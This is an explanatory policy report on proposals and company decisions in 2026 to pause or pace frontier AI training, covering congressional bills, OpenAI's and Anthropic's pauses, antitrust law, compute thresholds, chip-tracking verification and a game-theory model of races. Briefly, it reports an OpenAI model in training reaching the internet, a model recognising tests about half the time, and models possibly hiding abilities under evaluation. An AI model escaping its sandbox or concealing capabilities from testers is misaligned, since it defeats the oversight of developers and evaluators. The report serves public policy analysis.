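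Republican leaders have given simpler reasons. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Johnson's objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary pause, since legislatures adopt pauses to gain time to think.

### Prospects in the next Congress

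Neither house of Congress had voted on any of these bills by early December 2026. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that he had not seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor yet", as Saxena reported. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders, Casar, Schiff and Trahan would all have to reintroduce theirs. The SAFE draft has no formal status, so the lapse does not affect it.

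The new Congress will be friendlier to bills to pause frontier AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. At least one incoming member, William Lawrence of Michigan, campaigned for a pause on AI development.

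These majorities are large enough to pass a bill in the House but not to enact a pause over the President's objection. Even if every Democrat supported a pause bill, it would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, since Democrats hold 259 House seats, 31 House Republicans. Many Democrats would also not support the Sanders-Casar bill in its present form, since their colleagues have three milder bills to offer.

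Sponsors can also change a bill freely when they reintroduce it, without a committee vote or floor amendment that records what they gave up. Casar's skinny bill would drop the new department and the general pause but keep the part he thinks Republicans might accept. Randall Forsberg also made her main concession before any legislator voted. Her bilateral freeze, however, needed Moscow's consent, while a ban on self-improving AI could still take effect the day it became law.

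## How long a pause on AI training could last

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked AI laboratories in an open letter for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. No laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow.

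Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic was one of those laboratories, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, and that studying alignment on them felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That was a reason for researchers not to stop, but governments could still have used the six months to start writing rules.

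Amodei now wants the industry to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face breach in July. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes "pacing" rather than a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

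### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI first paused training after the Hugging Face breach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each job before letting it resume.

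OpenAI went further in August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the newest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, a level its safety policy calls "Critical".

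That policy commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, letting some training and evaluation continue under its strictest controls while many other jobs waited for more secure systems. It had concluded only that Astra might be at the Critical level, so it could argue that the commitment did not yet apply. Even a full halt under the policy could be short, because specifying safeguards can take less time than building them.

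OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the August pause. Outside testers had told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI model that was supposed to be training offline reached the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In a statement reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run more simulated attacks on its systems. Training restarted on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model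 training*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. No incident at Anthropic had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling the six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

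| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks | Eleven days | At least six weeks |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest run stayed on hold for longer | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work on less capable models | Smaller research runs; sales of existing models |
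| Trigger | Hugging Face breach; Astra's hacking ability | A model in training reached the internet | No incident |
| Outside checks | None announced | METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported weaknesses on 23 October | Evaluators working inside the company |
| Who decides when it ends | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The outside testers' report came three weeks after training resumed, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. The testers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so the pause probably ended with some weaknesses still in place. It might have lasted longer if an outside body had been involved in deciding when to restart. The pause did lead to a lasting rule that OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until it thinks its safeguards are good enough, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes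 training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

Outsiders know even less about Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a securities filing on 26 October. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so even this critic believes the company postponed something. The evaluators inside Anthropic could see whether a large run had started, but they can't make the company wait.

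Anthropic also used its delay for safety and security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models to safety and security teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress made by January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it could keep selling its newest products during the pause, as biotechnology companies could when they agreed in 1997 not to clone babies.

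Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches acknowledges that part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day. Still, investors did not treat the six-week delay as a serious loss. A year's delay, with no new model to sell, would test their patience much more.

### Why companies do not pause together

While OpenAI was pausing in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic postponed its own training weeks after OpenAI had resumed work. Each week that a company pauses, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has said that the company may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones.

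*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, quotes a July letter, signed by staff at several AI companies, that calls for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. That condition is sensible because a company that stops alone mostly changes who is in front, but any one rival can keep it from being met.

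In the United States, companies that agree to pause together may also break the law. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements among competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

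The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. In a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have met agreed safety standards. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little antitrust risk. If the companies sign an agreement with notification, inspection and penalties for leaving, the pause is more likely to hold, but those terms are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

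Companies also cannot count on a safety defence. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A judge might view catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company relying on that defence would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

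Amodei's September essay asked the government for antitrust waivers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Six days after he published it, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement. This is harder to prove than a case against a signed pause, since executives can agree in public without promising one another anything. But the suit gives company lawyers another reason to advise against a firmer commitment.

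Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Amodei wants legislation because he thinks voluntary measures will not make every company comply, UA.News reported, and he wants a law to slow development, not stop it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Anthropic has begun a small version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies.

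### What a fixed threshold allows after three years

If Congress enacted the hypothetical pause described near the start, then for three years no one could train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold limits the computation used to train a model, but not what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the best model a company could legally train would improve every year. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect such advances to make any fixed threshold out of date soon.

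How soon depends on the halving time, which is the time it takes for the computation needed to reach a given ability to fall by half. The table assumes that the halving time stays constant, that companies train right up to the limit, and that the pause does not slow efficiency research. Each entry is the number of operations a company would have needed, using the methods available on the first day of the pause, to match the best model it could legally train later.

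| Halving time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 months | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 months | 8 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.1 × 10²⁸ |

If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every six months, then after three years a company could use the permitted amount to train a model that would have taken 64 times as much at the start. To keep abilities from rising, regulators would have to lower the threshold to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations by then. Many more organisations can afford a training run of that size, so the law would have to cover them too.

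The halving time is hard to measure from outside the companies. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that estimate is of how well the models do tasks, not of the halving time. WPXI reported that METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. The same help could make training more efficient sooner.

A pause could slow progress in training efficiency, because researchers sometimes need very large runs to find out whether a method works. It could also speed that progress up, because a company barred from training larger models would have idle chips and researchers, and making smaller runs more efficient would be one of the few ways left to get ahead.

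Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, lowering it whenever a model matches the previous best with less computation. This would work only as long as the panel kept meeting. Officials prolonged the American pause on gain-of-function research by failing to appoint a review board. Failing to appoint a threshold panel would instead weaken a pause on AI training month by month, because the threshold would stay the same as training became more efficient. Companies that wanted the pause to end would have good reason to delay the appointments.

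A threshold may also cover the wrong stage. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that governments had largely written their AI rules assuming that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to models that reason more as they answer. Under a threshold like the one in the invented example, a company could keep the training run below the limit and spend far more computation on reasoning afterwards. The 2026 company pauses have a similar gap, since OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning and Anthropic's covers pretraining.

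Amodei would rather limit what models can do, forbidding companies to train or deploy a model above a set ability level without matching safeguards. More efficient training would not weaken such a limit. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a related proposal on the same day. They want to cap how far AI may surpass people and let companies raise the cap as safety methods improve, and they suggested measuring progress by how well models predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that laboratories calculate this measure differently.

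If a pause limited models' capabilities, regulators would depend on tests, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might hide what it can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to limit computation for a related reason, because tests cannot find dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A legislature could set both limits and require a company to stop when it reached either one.

### Checking that training has stopped

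Inspectors could check a limit on computation by tracking chips. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 12,900 chips working for 90 days. That many chips occupy a large building, use a lot of electricity and come from very few manufacturers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose three sets of controls. Governments would first limit who could buy advanced chips and cap how many were made. A global registry would then track each chip from factory to owner, and sellers would have to verify their customers and check where the chips were after the sale. Finally, manufacturers would build limits into the hardware. A chip might stop after a set number of operations until its owner got a new licence, or connect only to a fixed group of chips to prevent anyone from assembling a larger cluster.

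Each control would compensate for weaknesses in the others. Inspectors might know where a company's chips were but not how it was using them, and the company could say they were answering customers' questions. A licence that capped the chips' operations would limit the harm even if the company was lying. The registry would help inspectors notice missing chips, which an owner might be trying to modify.

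Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tools, particularly changes to hardware, are not ready. Chips already in data centres would lack the new limits, so a pause that began soon would depend on records and inspections. Inspectors would have to visit often, because a cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, a size that some regulatory proposals mention, could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. Monthly inspections might miss the whole run.

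Checking would also become harder as training became more efficient. If the number of chips needed to train a given model halved every six months, a company could match the 12,900-chip model after three years with about 200 chips. Governments would struggle to find every cluster of that size, even if they could find every cluster of 10,000. A pause that relies on tracking chips is therefore easiest to enforce in its first years, unless governments also reduce the number of chips in private hands.

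The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, uses this history to criticise Amodei's plan for a speed limit on self-improving AI. American and Soviet satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

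Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. An evaluator who can read internal messages and see the computing schedule would notice a large training run much sooner than someone watching by satellite. Altman said in September that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. This method depends on each government letting outsiders in, and no Chinese laboratory has made a similar offer. Even in the United States, an evaluator could report a violation, but stopping it would require a law.

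### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Critics of a moratorium argue that every country would gain by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues test this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their model, two countries competing to build superintelligence must each either race or pause. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

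Five quantities determine what the countries should do.

- Δ (delta) is the leading country's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, relative to the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.
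- s is the level of safety, which is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

If the other country pauses, a country does best by pausing too when

C ≥ W × Q × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

Here Q is the other country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, the boost a country gets from racing. The formula compares what a country would gain by breaking the pause with the extra risk it would run. The more valuable the prize and the larger the boost, the worse a catastrophe has to be for pausing to be the better choice.

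In a winner-takes-all contest with W at 1 and both Δ and σ at 0.1, the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both countries pause, and the other country has a 27 per cent chance. If only the country that is behind races, its chance rises to 62 per cent. Its threshold under the formula is 2.79, so it will keep to a joint pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 2.79 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The leader's threshold is only 0.39 because racing adds less to its chances.

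Now suppose that both countries put the cost at 3. Their expected payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | The country behind pauses | The country behind races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.10 and 0.25 |
| Leader races | 0.37 and −0.34 | 0.17 and −0.22 |

If both countries pause, neither gains by racing instead. The country behind would get 0.25 rather than 0.27, and the leader would get 0.37 rather than 0.73. But if both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. Both would prefer a joint pause, yet they could keep racing because they don't trust each other. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". A treaty and inspections would help here, because each side mainly needs confidence that the other has stopped.

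The trailing country prefers the pause by only about 0.02, though, so a small change in its views could end the pause. If it came to think that a catastrophe would be 2.5 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 3 times, it would race.

The threshold also depends on other assumptions. If losing safely were less bad, with W at 0.7, the threshold for the country behind would drop from 2.79 to 1.65. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15, the threshold would rise to 4.75. The 15 per cent is Roussel and colleagues' own estimate, based on surveys of researchers whose answers vary widely. A government that believed its own laboratories were careful would choose a lower figure.

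Doubling the lead, Δ, to 0.2 raises the threshold for the country behind to 3.56, so at a cost of 3 it would race even while the leader paused. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Amodei wants the United States to slow down while using export controls to stay ahead of China, and the New Indian Express article objects that this plan assumes exactly such a situation. Under the model's formula, moderate export controls could make China less willing to join a pause. A very large lead would make its consent less important, because with Δ at 0.5 the country behind would have only about a 3 per cent chance of winning even if it raced alone.

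The model's weakest assumption is that a country that pauses can still win, and that its AI would then be completely safe. A pause would delay the benefits for everyone, and nobody knows whether the extra time would be enough to make superintelligence safe. A government that doubted it would be enough would value the pause less than the model assumes.

The countries in the model also choose only once, so it can help explain why a pause might begin but not how long it would last. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a contest over time, pausing would be rational until a country gained less from further safety work than from getting ahead of its rival. On that view, a pause is most at risk when safety research slows or one side nears a breakthrough. They also note that they treat each country as a single actor, although an American president may care more about the next election than about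 the national interest in twenty years.

Some argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing the 2023 letter, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. Public concern has grown, but the model's prediction depends on the opinion of whoever decides whether to race. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing American companies of "fearmongering", White reported, and China has no plans to slow down. The head of its security ministry did call AI a possible threat to the Communist Party, but mainly because of cyberattacks and biased information. Trump has dismissed AI catastrophe as a hoax and described the contest as winner-takes-all. When leaders put little weight on catastrophe and see the prize as the highest possible, the model predicts a race.

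### Copying, hiding and catching up

Al Ramiah and colleagues take encouragement from treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and against chemical weapons, which combine legal bans with inspections. The usual objection is that software is different, because a uranium enrichment plant is hard to move and leaves physical traces, whereas anyone who steals a trained model can copy it in hours and run it elsewhere.

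The objection is right about finished models but applies less to training new ones, which still requires thousands of chips in one place or in closely connected places. A pause on training therefore resembles a limit on enrichment plants more than a ban on a computer program. Theft remains a danger, because a rival with a stolen model could skip the expensive stages and improve it with far fewer chips. Partly for this reason, Anthropic is using its delay to move sensitive training to isolated computers. A government that paused training without protecting existing models would give its rivals time to steal them.

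Rivals could also gain from a pause without stealing anything. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese companies kept up their pace while every American company stopped, a six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The six-month pause requested in 2023 would use up at least half of it, and possibly all. A three-year pause, as in the invented law, would leave China well ahead unless it also stopped.

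This calculation probably overstates how fast China would catch up. Some Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, and during a pause they would have no newer American models to learn from. Advancing the frontier is also slower than catching up to it. But a government would have to act on this judgement before it could test it, and the companies affected by the pause would cite new Chinese models as evidence that it had failed.

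A pause might do less economic harm at home than critics suggest. People could keep using the models they already have, as 80,000 Hours points out, and businesses are still learning what to do with them. Most customers would therefore lose little and might not press Congress to end the pause. They would have pressed Congress if it had let taxes on internet access return. The losses from a pause would fall mainly on investors and the companies that build the models. In January 2027 Anthropic will be the first of those companies to decide whether to extend a delay that no incident forced on it.
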